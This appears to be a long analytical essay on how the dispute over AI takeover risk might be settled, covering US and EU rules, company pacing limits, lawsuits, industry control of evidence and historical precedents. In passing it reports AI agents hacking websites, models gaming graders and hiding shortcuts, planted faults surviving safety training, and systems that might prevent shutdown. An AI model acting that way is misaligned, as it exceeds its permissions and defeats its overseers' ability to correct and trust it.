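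The FRONTIER Act is the weakest rule of the three but could be a useful source of information. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the version introduced in July, treats it as mainly a bill about visibility. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the November revision added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

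Approvals under the MONITOR Act would be good evidence of safety only if verifiers sometimes refused to give them. If companies could choose and pay their verifiers, as they do with financial auditors, the verifiers would have a reason to avoid refusing.

Whether any of these bills passes will depend on political support. On 15 September Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described senators of both parties pressing for a vote on an earlier AI bill. The same day Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. His administration has since moved some way towards regulation. The Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR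 Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Christiano's forecast for the next year is right, much of the risk would come before then, when only the bill's emergency powers would apply.

### What Europe can already demand

Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and to report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrections. The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software for choosing job applicants, until December 2027, but those rules have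 little to do with loss of control.

The EU AI Office's power to run evaluations is the only one of its powers that could produce new evidence. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the office will still miss important decisions behind a company's safety claim. These are decisions about what counts as safe, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and no rule compels the company to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public list of such decisions, so that outsiders could see which ones each company had made.

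Her point is good, because a company that keeps testing until it gets a pass can report a true result that means very little. The 1926 committee on leaded petrol at least described the men it studied and its timetable, so readers could see the limits of its study. Under current European rules, readers might not learn the equivalent facts about an AI model.

California, where most of the leading companies are based, passed its own frontier AI law in 2025, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect policy well beyond the state. In November the state's leaders proposed adding emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the companies.

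### The companies' own limits

The companies are also proposing rules for themselves. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The office of Rep. Whitesides describes it as a request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

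Several company leaders went further at the end of November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as people became more capable and confidence in safety measures grew. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a speed limit on AI development. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Amodei delayed training his company's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

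A limit needs a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model first learns by guessing the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in huge amounts of writing. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the right word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt a series of limits based on this and other measures, and promise not to cross each one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

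Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to collaborate and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a company at its limit could keep improving its models by doing more of it. Loss is also easy to game, for instance by measuring it on a kind of text that the model handles badly.

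The last objection is the most serious because, in experiments on OpenAI's o3, models paid more attention to pleasing the grader as reinforcement learning went on. Limiting only perplexity might therefore push companies towards the kind of training that worries people most.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the computing power companies spend on making models more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid it, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds progress. Such a limit would be harder to game than a score, but someone would have to inspect how companies use their computers.

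Either kind of limit would depend on the facts if an outsider checked whether the safeguards worked. If each company judged its own progress, a firm with a valuable model waiting for release would have a strong reason to decide that it had met the condition. Amodei's delay is mildly encouraging, since Anthropic lost time by it. But six weeks is short, and the company chose the delay, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a test result showed that it needed to wait a year.

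### Two lawsuits

On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that company leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. On this theory, a slowdown leaves customers with a worse product than competition would have. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law to let companies hold safety talks. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

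American antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrain trade, but it doesn't forbid them from reaching the same decision separately. The subscribers therefore have to show an agreement, and speeches in favour of the same policy are fairly weak evidence of one. The distinction may also explain why Pachocki proposes that each company adopt the limits individually.

If AI companies agreed to a slowdown, the danger of AI might not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings, but the Court held that antitrust law does not allow the argument that competition itself is dangerous. A judge who followed that precedent could rule against the AI companies whether or not the slowdown was protecting anyone, so the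 ruling would have a truth-tracking ratio close to 1.

The other suit asks for the opposite, a halt to frontier AI development. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed it in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. They cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

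A court could dismiss the nonprofits' case without considering the danger. California law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, for example, and the court could find that the nonprofits had not. But if the case went ahead, the companies might have to hand over internal documents, which could improve the evidence even if the plaintiffs lost. Lawsuits over Roundup revealed Monsanto's contract with the journal editor who retracted Séralini's paper, which was useful to people on both sides.

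### Whether everyday use makes the question fade

People might stop worrying about AI because they use it every day and nothing terrible happens. So far, American polls do not show this. The Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who had used ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to 34%. Over the same period, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life barely moved, from 52% to 50%. That share had been 37% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

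Pew's question covers jobs, fake videos and much else, so it doesn't specifically measure fear of an AI takeover. But if the public were getting bored with AI or reassured by experience, overall concern would probably have fallen. A more recent poll for the newsletter *Transformer* found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

Politicians' attention has been less steady. On 4 September 2026, Irwin (2026) described Congress as preoccupied with other things in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. The bipartisan push for a vote came eleven days later. Attention that rises this fast after bad news may fall just as fast in a year with little of it.

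If the dispute faded, that would be weak evidence of safety. Millions of uneventful conversations are good evidence that chatbots don't often harm their users, but much weaker evidence about a more capable system running a company's research with little supervision, because few of those users ever see one. A long quiet period would be stronger evidence if people could see the incidents that did happen.

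Media research gives another reason to doubt that evidence would calm the dispute. *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* argues that public engagement with AI, as traced through the media, resembles a political conflict displaced onto technology more than a technical controversy. If so, the dispute could fade when the politics changed, and it could also continue after the technical question was answered.

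### Who holds the evidence

The case for capture starts with the companies' control of the models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) found that, among computer science professors at four leading universities whose funding they could determine, more than half had received money from large technology companies. They compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of medical research.

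Industry money reaches politics too. OpenSecrets, which tracks political money in the United States, counted more than 450 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, almost three times as many as the year before. When Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, 15 described companies influencing regulation by setting the agenda and 10 described influence over academics. The interviews recorded experts' impressions and did not measure how far any policy changed.

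Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It set out to discourage AI regulation with more than $100 million from donors including Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman later co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits. He may have changed his mind, or he may prefer that companies, rather than Congress, write the limits.

Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded company, faced a similar accusation in October, when *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim thought business interests had won out. Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic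 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic also controls what outsiders can publish about its models. When METR's staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company, Anthropic had the right to redact whatever was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and a good one for anyone who wants a slower race, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

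Anthropic's power to redact METR's assessment differs from the Ethyl Corporation's veto over the Bureau of Mines because METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters.

Companies can also withhold bad news more directly. Irwin cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another, and that company officials learned of this weeks before it became public. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, one of whom believed the reason was putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. That is one side's account of an employment dispute, but the firings may discourage other employees from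 speaking up.

The reply to the capture argument is that the companies have published a good deal against their own interest, including figures that alarm legislators, which an industry that had fully captured the question would not do. Google disclosed the training error that taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, and Anthropic's researchers showed that safety training could fail to remove a planted fault. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. By the company's estimate, which relies on ratings by its own models, Claude led 26% of that research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the kind of access its own risk assessors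 have.

A sceptic could answer that the companies choose which failures to publish. Publications that embarrass a company are still evidence against full capture, since Kehoe's laboratory produced very few of them. But the published failures mostly come from experiments that the companies designed, while Reuters made the German incident public. A better test would be whether companies disclose failures promptly when disclosure would delay a profitable release.

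The critics also have financial backers. The foundation Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long been the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. The foundation has paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's studies of disagreement about AI and has supported the charity that publishes *Transformer*, the newsletter that did much of the reporting on Anthropic's draft bill. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a political group that supports AI regulation. By October, PACs that favor AI safety had become a major source of election money, while Leading the Future reported no new donations for the previous quarter.

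Funders who already believe AI is dangerous could bias which questions researchers ask and which results they publicise. But they don't own the models, so they can't block access to the evidence. The AI companies' control over that evidence is the larger problem for outsiders, because if the models were dangerous, the clearest signs would probably appear first in records that only the companies can see.

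### A visible accident

An accident could end the dispute faster than any panel. A small test of this came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 23 July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. The bill would also require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). By October the Republican chairman of the House committee that handles much technology law supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

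Incidents depend on the facts more than most of the other routes do, because agents that often ignore their operators' wishes will cause more of them. But an accident can also narrow a dispute, as the July bill shows. A kill switch is a sensible answer to an agent that people can catch and turn off. The worried side fears a system that could prevent people from turning it off, and a law requiring the switch doesn't show whether it would work on such a system. Similarly, much of the reform after the deaths at Bayway concerned the handling of concentrated tetraethyl lead, and the public kept breathing lead dust.

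An incident might also involve people using AI as a weapon, for example to attack a hospital network. This would be good evidence about misuse but very little about whether AI systems have goals of their own. Frightened legislators might still pass one law and consider both problems solved.

The most useful accident for settling the dispute would be serious enough to convince people of the risk but mild enough to survive. Whether to expect one depends on how the danger would develop. If AI systems gradually acquire unwanted goals and the power to act on them, there should be many failed attempts to pursue those goals, and a few years without any would be reassuring. But a system that could predict that an early attempt would fail might not make one, in which case a few years without attempts would be weak evidence of safety.

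### One dispute or many

All of these routes assume there is a single question to settle. But the sociologist Noortje Marres and her colleagues have called AI a "super-controversy", in which disputes over particular systems add to a larger one about the technology and the industry behind it.

In autumn 2021, the British team of the Shaping AI project asked specialists in AI and society to name the main AI controversies of the previous ten years. Facial recognition came up most often, along with biased data and the research culture of technology companies. Shaping AI's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023) describes a London workshop in March 2023 at which about 35 experts examined five of the disputes and judged, among other things, how solvable each was.

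| Dispute | Solvability |
|---|---|
| Racial bias in COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending | Easy and hard |
| The sharing of British patients' records with Google DeepMind | Easy and hard |
| A program that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs | Hard |
| Whether machine learning can lead to general intelligence | Mostly easy |
| The harms of large language models | Hard |

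In the two disputes with mixed verdicts, a technical fix might settle only part of the disagreement. An engineer could see bias in COMPAS as a minor fault that a better model or more data would fix. Others saw it as a result of inequality in the American justice system, which no change to the software would remove. Similarly, in the takeover dispute, a perfectly obedient superintelligence would resolve Christiano's worry about control but not the question of who gets to give it orders; concern about the power of technology companies ran through all five disputes in the study.

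*A tale of two controversies* (Poletti, Marres and colleagues, 2026) extended the consultation to France, Germany and Canada. Its title contrasts frictions that arise in particular places with a "generative AI tsunami". *The shape-shifter* (Gobbo, Marres and colleagues, 2026) presents the workshop method, in which participants rearrange physical objects, as a way to draw out disagreements. The method is good at finding issues that a narrow debate has left out, but it isn't designed to test whether any claim is true.

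Shaping AI's 2023 workshop report criticized the way a few industry voices, such as Elon Musk's, dominated the discussion. On this view, debate about future catastrophe could draw attention away from harms that people already suffer. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of that claim in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured individual attitudes after a single exposure, so they don't show whether a parliament with limited time can take on both subjects.

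The takeover claim can reasonably be treated as one dispute within the larger controversy because its answer doesn't depend on anybody's politics. The larger controversy has no single answer and might never end. People may mistake the end of one part for the end of another. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. If the company settled and improved its protections for children, many people might reasonably think the authorities had dealt with AI safety, but the settlement wouldn't affect whether anyone could control a more capable model.

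### When deployment comes first

The dispute could also become moot before anyone settles it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in which people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol fits this pattern well, since evidence of harm alone did not end its use and it took catalytic converters to do so.

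AI may reach that point faster. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, was more capable than its predecessors and harder to monitor, and millions of people soon had another reason to want it. In November Hashim and colleagues wrote that some people in the AI safety community had given up on a policy solution because they thought disaster was too close, and called this defeatist and premature. The rapid arrival of three detailed bills gives their view some support, but so far companies have deployed new models much faster than Congress has passed laws.

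If companies, hospitals and armies came to depend on advanced AI, opponents could still demand better monitoring, but few governments would switch off systems that ran their banks or defences. The argument might then die out because there would be no decision left to argue over. Commercial and military pressure would bring this about, and that pressure would be much the same whether the systems were safe or were dangerous but behaved well in their first years.

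Companies can sometimes resist the pressure, as Anthropic's delay shows. Early deployment also produces evidence, because each month of use gives engineers more chances to find faults while people can still correct them. How useful that evidence is depends on whether companies can still withdraw a model and whether they tell others when they have had to.

A takeover would end the dispute too, and the ending would match the facts, but too late for anyone to use the answer.

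## What the past cases have in common and how far AI resembles them

People on both sides of the AI dispute appeal to history, and both can easily find a precedent, such as recombinant DNA for reassurance or leaded petrol for a warning. The table compares the five older disputes on the same six features.

| Dispute | Route to closure | Could anyone measure the danger before harm was widespread? | Who controlled the measurements? | Was there a cheap substitute? | Could people reverse the harm? | How long until anyone could check the outcome? |
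|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Regulation, then resolution | Partly: chlorine by 1977, a clear ozone loss only in 1985 | Public research bodies in several countries | Yes for spray cans; costlier ones later for other uses | Yes, over many decades | 11 years from the first warning |
| Leaded petrol | Capture | Not by comparing people who all carried lead | The industry, through Kehoe's laboratory | Yes, alcohol and benzene blends, with drawbacks | Lead levels fell fast, but harm to children's brains largely lasts | About 40 to 50 years |
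| Recombinant DNA | Regulation, then consensus | Partly: experiments could detect infection but not slow cancers | The NIH and the scientists it funded | Yes, weakened bacteria for the same work | Not if an organism had spread | Weeks for acute illness, decades for cancer |
| GM crops | Consensus among scientists, regulation that varies by country | Largely, apart from rare or slow harms | Companies, later joined by publicly funded teams | Yes, conventional seed | Mostly, though resistant weeds remain | About 20 years, until the long feeding trials |
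| Nuclear power | Exhaustion in the US, regulation in Germany, then reopening | No, engineers could only estimate it | Until 1975, an agency that also promoted reactors | Yes, coal and gas, with harms of their own | Not after a meltdown | About 50 years, and then only roughly |

### What went with a correct ending

The ozone dispute ended with the right answer, but the leaded petrol dispute ended with the wrong one. As far as anyone can tell, scientists were also right that ordinary gene cloning in E. coli K-12 was safe, and so were the GM foods that people have eaten since 1996. American utilities stopped ordering reactors before anyone had settled how dangerous reactors were, so that dispute produced no answer to judge as right or wrong.

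An interested party had some control over the measurements both in controversies that ended well and in those that ended badly. The NIH regulated research that it also paid for, and seed companies ran the first tests on their own crops. Leaded petrol was different because for about forty years nobody outside the industry had both the means and a reason to check its measurements. By contrast, British researchers fed E. coli K-12 to volunteers, and governments that disliked GM maize paid for feeding trials. The important thing seems to be whether someone with no stake in the answer can run a test that might find harm.

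All the technologies had some kind of substitute, so having one explains little. Who would profit from the substitute seems to matter more. DuPont expected to sell the replacements for CFCs, whereas the Ethyl Corporation existed to sell one additive and would have lost its business if drivers had switched to benzene blends.

These patterns are weaker than they look. Only the ozone and leaded petrol disputes reached a verdict on a danger that proved real, so only they directly test whether a process catches real dangers. Scientists judged K-12 and GM food safe, apparently correctly, but a careless process would probably have reached the same verdict.

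Six features and four verdicts also leave a lot of room for coincidence. Suppose each feature were a simple yes or no that fell at random and had no effect on the ending. A given feature would match the four verdicts perfectly, or be their exact opposite, 2 times in 16. The chance that at least one of the six would do so is

1 − (7/8)⁶ ≈ 55%

It would not be surprising to find a pattern that fits all four verdicts, even if none of the features mattered. The cases are also not a random sample, since four are the precedents people usually cite and leaded petrol was included because it ended badly.

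### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A larger sample exists for a slightly different question, which is how often governments have acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner examined this in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The editors of the first volume, published in 2001, had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

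The chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers collected 88 cases by searching for published claims of over-regulation and interviewing people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted a case as a false positive only if authorities had imposed a measure against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for national reviews, and then for journal articles.

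| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | GM organisms |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites, which can form carcinogens in the body but prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

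The false positives were the American warning label on saccharin, limits on irradiated food, extra maize planting in 1971 against a blight that did much less damage than officials feared, and the swine flu campaign of 1976. That January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a strain that resembled the 1918 flu, and one died. The experts President Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic came, and officials stopped the campaign after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because some of them developed a rare nerve disease. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but according to the minutes, his committee never really discussed this.

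The review does reflect badly on the critics of regulation. A few of their books supplied most of the 88 cases, and the list of supposed false alarms included global warming and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. But a collection of examples of needless alarm isn't a random sample of alarms, so four in 88 isn't the rate at which warnings prove false. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false positives are rare compared with dangers that authorities missed. Their sample can't support that comparison, because the editors of the first volume chose cases in which authorities had missed a danger.

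The definition also leaves out some of the alarms that matter most for the AI question. Hansen and Tickner do not count the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism as a false positive, because no government restricted the vaccine. That is reasonable in a study of regulation, but for someone who wants to know how often warnings are wrong, the autism claim is one of the clearest false alarms on the list.

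The largest category is undecided cases, which make up 32 of the 64 that remain after excluding the unregulated alarms, the trade-offs and the narrow definitions. False positives would make up 6% of the 64 if all the undecided risks proved real, and 56% if they all proved harmless and authorities had regulated each of them. Some verdicts would probably change now, because the large public feeding trials of GM maize finished after the review.

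In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) called testing the precautionary principle against cases an excellent idea, but objected that the researchers had used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. Some of their cases support his objection. They classed monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that the FDA considers safe, as a real risk. They also wrote that Rasmussen's estimates for nuclear power ignored human error, although his team had named it as a main cause of core melts. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but stand by their finding that genuine false positives are few.

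PreventionWeb's summary of the report went further and concluded from the four cases that precaution is "nearly always beneficial". That does not follow, since a measure against a real risk can still cost more than it saves. The fair conclusion is only that many of the famous "scares" people list as false alarms were not false alarms, and that nobody yet knows about many others.

### Measuring agreement from citations

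Hansen and his colleagues had to judge for themselves whether scientists agreed. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, tried to measure agreement without relying on anyone's expert judgement. They treated the papers on a question as a network joined by citations, and measured how strongly the network split into camps that mostly cited themselves. The usual measure of such a split is modularity:

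modularity = share of citations within camps − share expected by chance

Modularity is the share of citations that stay within camps minus the share expected by chance, so if 80% stay within camps when chance would give 50%, the modularity is 0.3. Shwed and Bearman found that divisions within the citation network matter less to it as a consensus forms. They tested this on claims that scientists now treat as facts, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, a later reply to critics, they wrote that research on smoking in the 1950s kept returning to the same questions, whereas climate research kept moving on to new ones.

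Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark criticized the method in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) for treating a missing citation as a disagreement. Two groups may fail to cite each other because they work on different things, and a researcher may cite an opponent only to attack him. This would be a serious problem in the AI dispute. Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), describe a loose division between scholars who study the present harms of AI and those who study its long-term dangers. A lack of citations between the two groups could mean that they disagree about AI takeover or that they seldom discuss the same question.

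Even a perfect measure of agreement among researchers would not show whether they were right. If someone had mapped the research on lead and health in 1950, they would probably have found agreement, because Kehoe's group had written so much of it.

### Mistakes that leave no record

The past cases include only controversies that humanity survived. If people dismissed a danger and it then killed everyone, nobody would be left to record the mistake.

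Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 safe worlds and 100 dangerous ones, and that people in each dismiss ten warnings of total destruction. Every warning is false in the safe worlds, while each has a 10% chance of being true in the dangerous ones. All the safe worlds survive, and so do about 35 of the dangerous ones, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. Historians in all of the roughly 135 surviving worlds find the same record of ten false alarms, so they can't tell from the record alone which kind of world they live in.

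Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence that we live in the safe kind of world. If it is, it favours that kind by 100 to 35, or about 2.9 to 1. If it isn't, because historians could never have observed anything else, the ratio is 1 to 1. Either way, the clean record is much weaker evidence than it would be if people could also observe the worlds that failed.

Makrehchi's *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) lists seven great upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and finds that all of them were eventually governable. Makrehchi still thinks AI might bring an extreme disaster, but uses the list as evidence that most of AI's effects will be manageable. No such list could include an upheaval that ended everything, because nobody would have survived to compile it. Makrehchi's list also includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and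 diseases between continents after 1492. It destroyed the societies of many peoples of the Americas, and the institutions that later governed it mostly belonged to the invaders.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws almost the opposite lesson. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it (Sundaram, 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*). He thinks people have avoided drawing one so far mainly by luck. The record can't confirm this either, because survivors would see only harmless draws whether the urn held many black balls or none.

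Physicists once found a partial way around the selection problem. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes the fear in 1999 that a new particle collider at Brookhaven might produce strangelets, a hypothetical kind of matter that could destroy the planet. One group of physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had bombarded the Moon without destroying it, and used this to calculate an upper limit on the risk, which ranged from two in 100 billion to one in 100,000 depending on their assumptions. Another group used the frequency of supernovae to set the limit at two in 100 million. The supernova method is less affected by the selection problem, because people could survive the destruction of distant stars and count the explosions, whereas a catastrophe on the Moon might have destroyed the Earth as well, leaving no one to observe it.

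AI has no evidence comparable to the supernovae, because nobody has seen any other civilisation build superintelligence and observed the outcome. The closest thing to a natural experiment is Hinton's comparison between more and less intelligent species, which is not very reassuring.

### Where AI fits in the table

The comparison below treats the dispute as being about an AI takeover. People's disputes over bias, jobs or copyright would have different entries.

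| Feature | AI in December 2026 | Nearest past case |
|---|---|---|
| Route to closure | Still open | None |
| Could anyone measure the danger before harm was widespread? | Unwanted tendencies in models, partly; a takeover, no | Nuclear power |
| Who controls the measurements? | Mostly the developers | Leaded petrol, in a milder form |
| Is there a cheap substitute? | Weaker or narrower systems, for some uses | GM crops |
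| Could people reverse the harm? | They can usually withdraw a faulty model, but could not undo a takeover | Recombinant DNA |
| How long until anyone can check the outcome? | A few years on Christiano's forecast, decades on Narayanan and Kapoor's | Ozone at the earliest, leaded petrol at the latest |

Risk is harder to measure for AI than it was for reactors, whose parts at least had failure records. AI researchers can test auditors on planted faults, but only on faults that someone has thought of. The ozone models of the early 1980s failed because they lacked a kind of reaction that nobody had thought of.

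Control of the measurements is the most worrying comparison, because on this point AI is closest to the one dispute that ended with the wrong answer, though the resemblance is only partial. Outside evaluators have examined some of the companies' internal models and can disclose when a company has redacted their findings. Anyone with enough computing power can also run models whose developers have released the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Outsiders could not have used Kehoe's laboratory in this way. But they can't run the most capable AI models themselves.

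A hospital that wants software to read scans could probably use a narrow program, much as a farmer can go back to conventional seed. A company trying to build the most capable general system has no such substitute, because a weaker system would defeat the purpose. If a company developed a safer way to build equally capable systems, it would gain from a rule that forced its rivals to switch, so its warnings would deserve the same skepticism as DuPont's.

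The last two features are worse in combination. Correcting the mistake about lead took forty years, which was too late for many children but still helped the next generation. If a harm were irreversible and people could recognise it only when it happened, they could not correct their mistake afterwards. That is why the molecular biologists were right to worry about an escaped organism, even though they were probably wrong about K-12.

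### What others have drawn from the precedents

In *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that worries about AI, Katja Grace asked how closely the 1975 meeting resembled efforts to prepare for advanced AI. Critics thought AI safety work unpromising because the danger was unfamiliar and hard to predict, few eminent scientists were concerned, the remedies had few other uses, feedback was scarce, and people were acting at least 15 years ahead. Asilomar shared most of these handicaps to some degree. The main differences were that eminent scientists led the effort and the experiments they feared were already possible.

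Both differences between AI and Asilomar have shrunk since Grace wrote in 2015. Hinton and Bengio are as eminent in their field as Berg was in his, and Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within three years.

The implications of the match are less clear. Grace concluded that the dangers the scientists feared were close to non-existent, so the conference's ability to prevent them is untested. People working on nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI have nonetheless all taken Asilomar as a model, Sundaram notes. Grace also considered what would have happened if the dangers had been real. Suppose dangerous organisms escaped about once a month and the precautions halved the rate. If the organisms caused a brief stomach ache, the precautions would prevent half the harm. If one escape could destroy civilisation, they would delay the end by about a month. The same reasoning applies to any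 AI safeguard that makes failures rarer when a single failure could be final.

The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser compare AI with early nuclear research, recombinant DNA and the polygraph in "Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make" (*Issues in Science and Technology*). They first conclude that it is not enough for experts to police themselves. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Some journals agreed, but Soviet physicists noticed that such papers had become scarce and took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible. With recombinant DNA, the Asilomar rules were only a start, since Cambridge and several other American cities held their own reviews. Cambridge then became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so public scrutiny evidently did not drive the research away.

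Their evidence supports that conclusion fairly well, but the conclusion is mainly about legitimacy and trust, and a fair public review can still miss a danger.

Stix and Maas want experts on AI's near-term and long-term harms to cooperate on policies they can both support. They argue that a public quarrel weakened the influence of nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s, while scientists who agreed on their policy goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. This may be good advice for winning influence, but the more experts hide their differences, the less an outsider can learn from their agreement, as happened with the geneticists' 1956 report on radiation.

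AI is most often compared with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. They describe a similar scale of possible harm and a similar rivalry between states, but also large differences, including AI's speed, the dominance of private companies, the difficulty of verifying what software does, and the lack of a shared shock like Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides warnings about policies that fail, and makes bold proposals seem open to discussion.

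One of the warnings is that a leading AI developer could not count on a long secret lead in which to solve safety problems. The philosopher Toby Ord inferred this after finding that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The inference is sensible because it requires only the assumption that valuable secrets leak. Inferences about treaties are weaker because they often rest on one or two Cold War negotiations.

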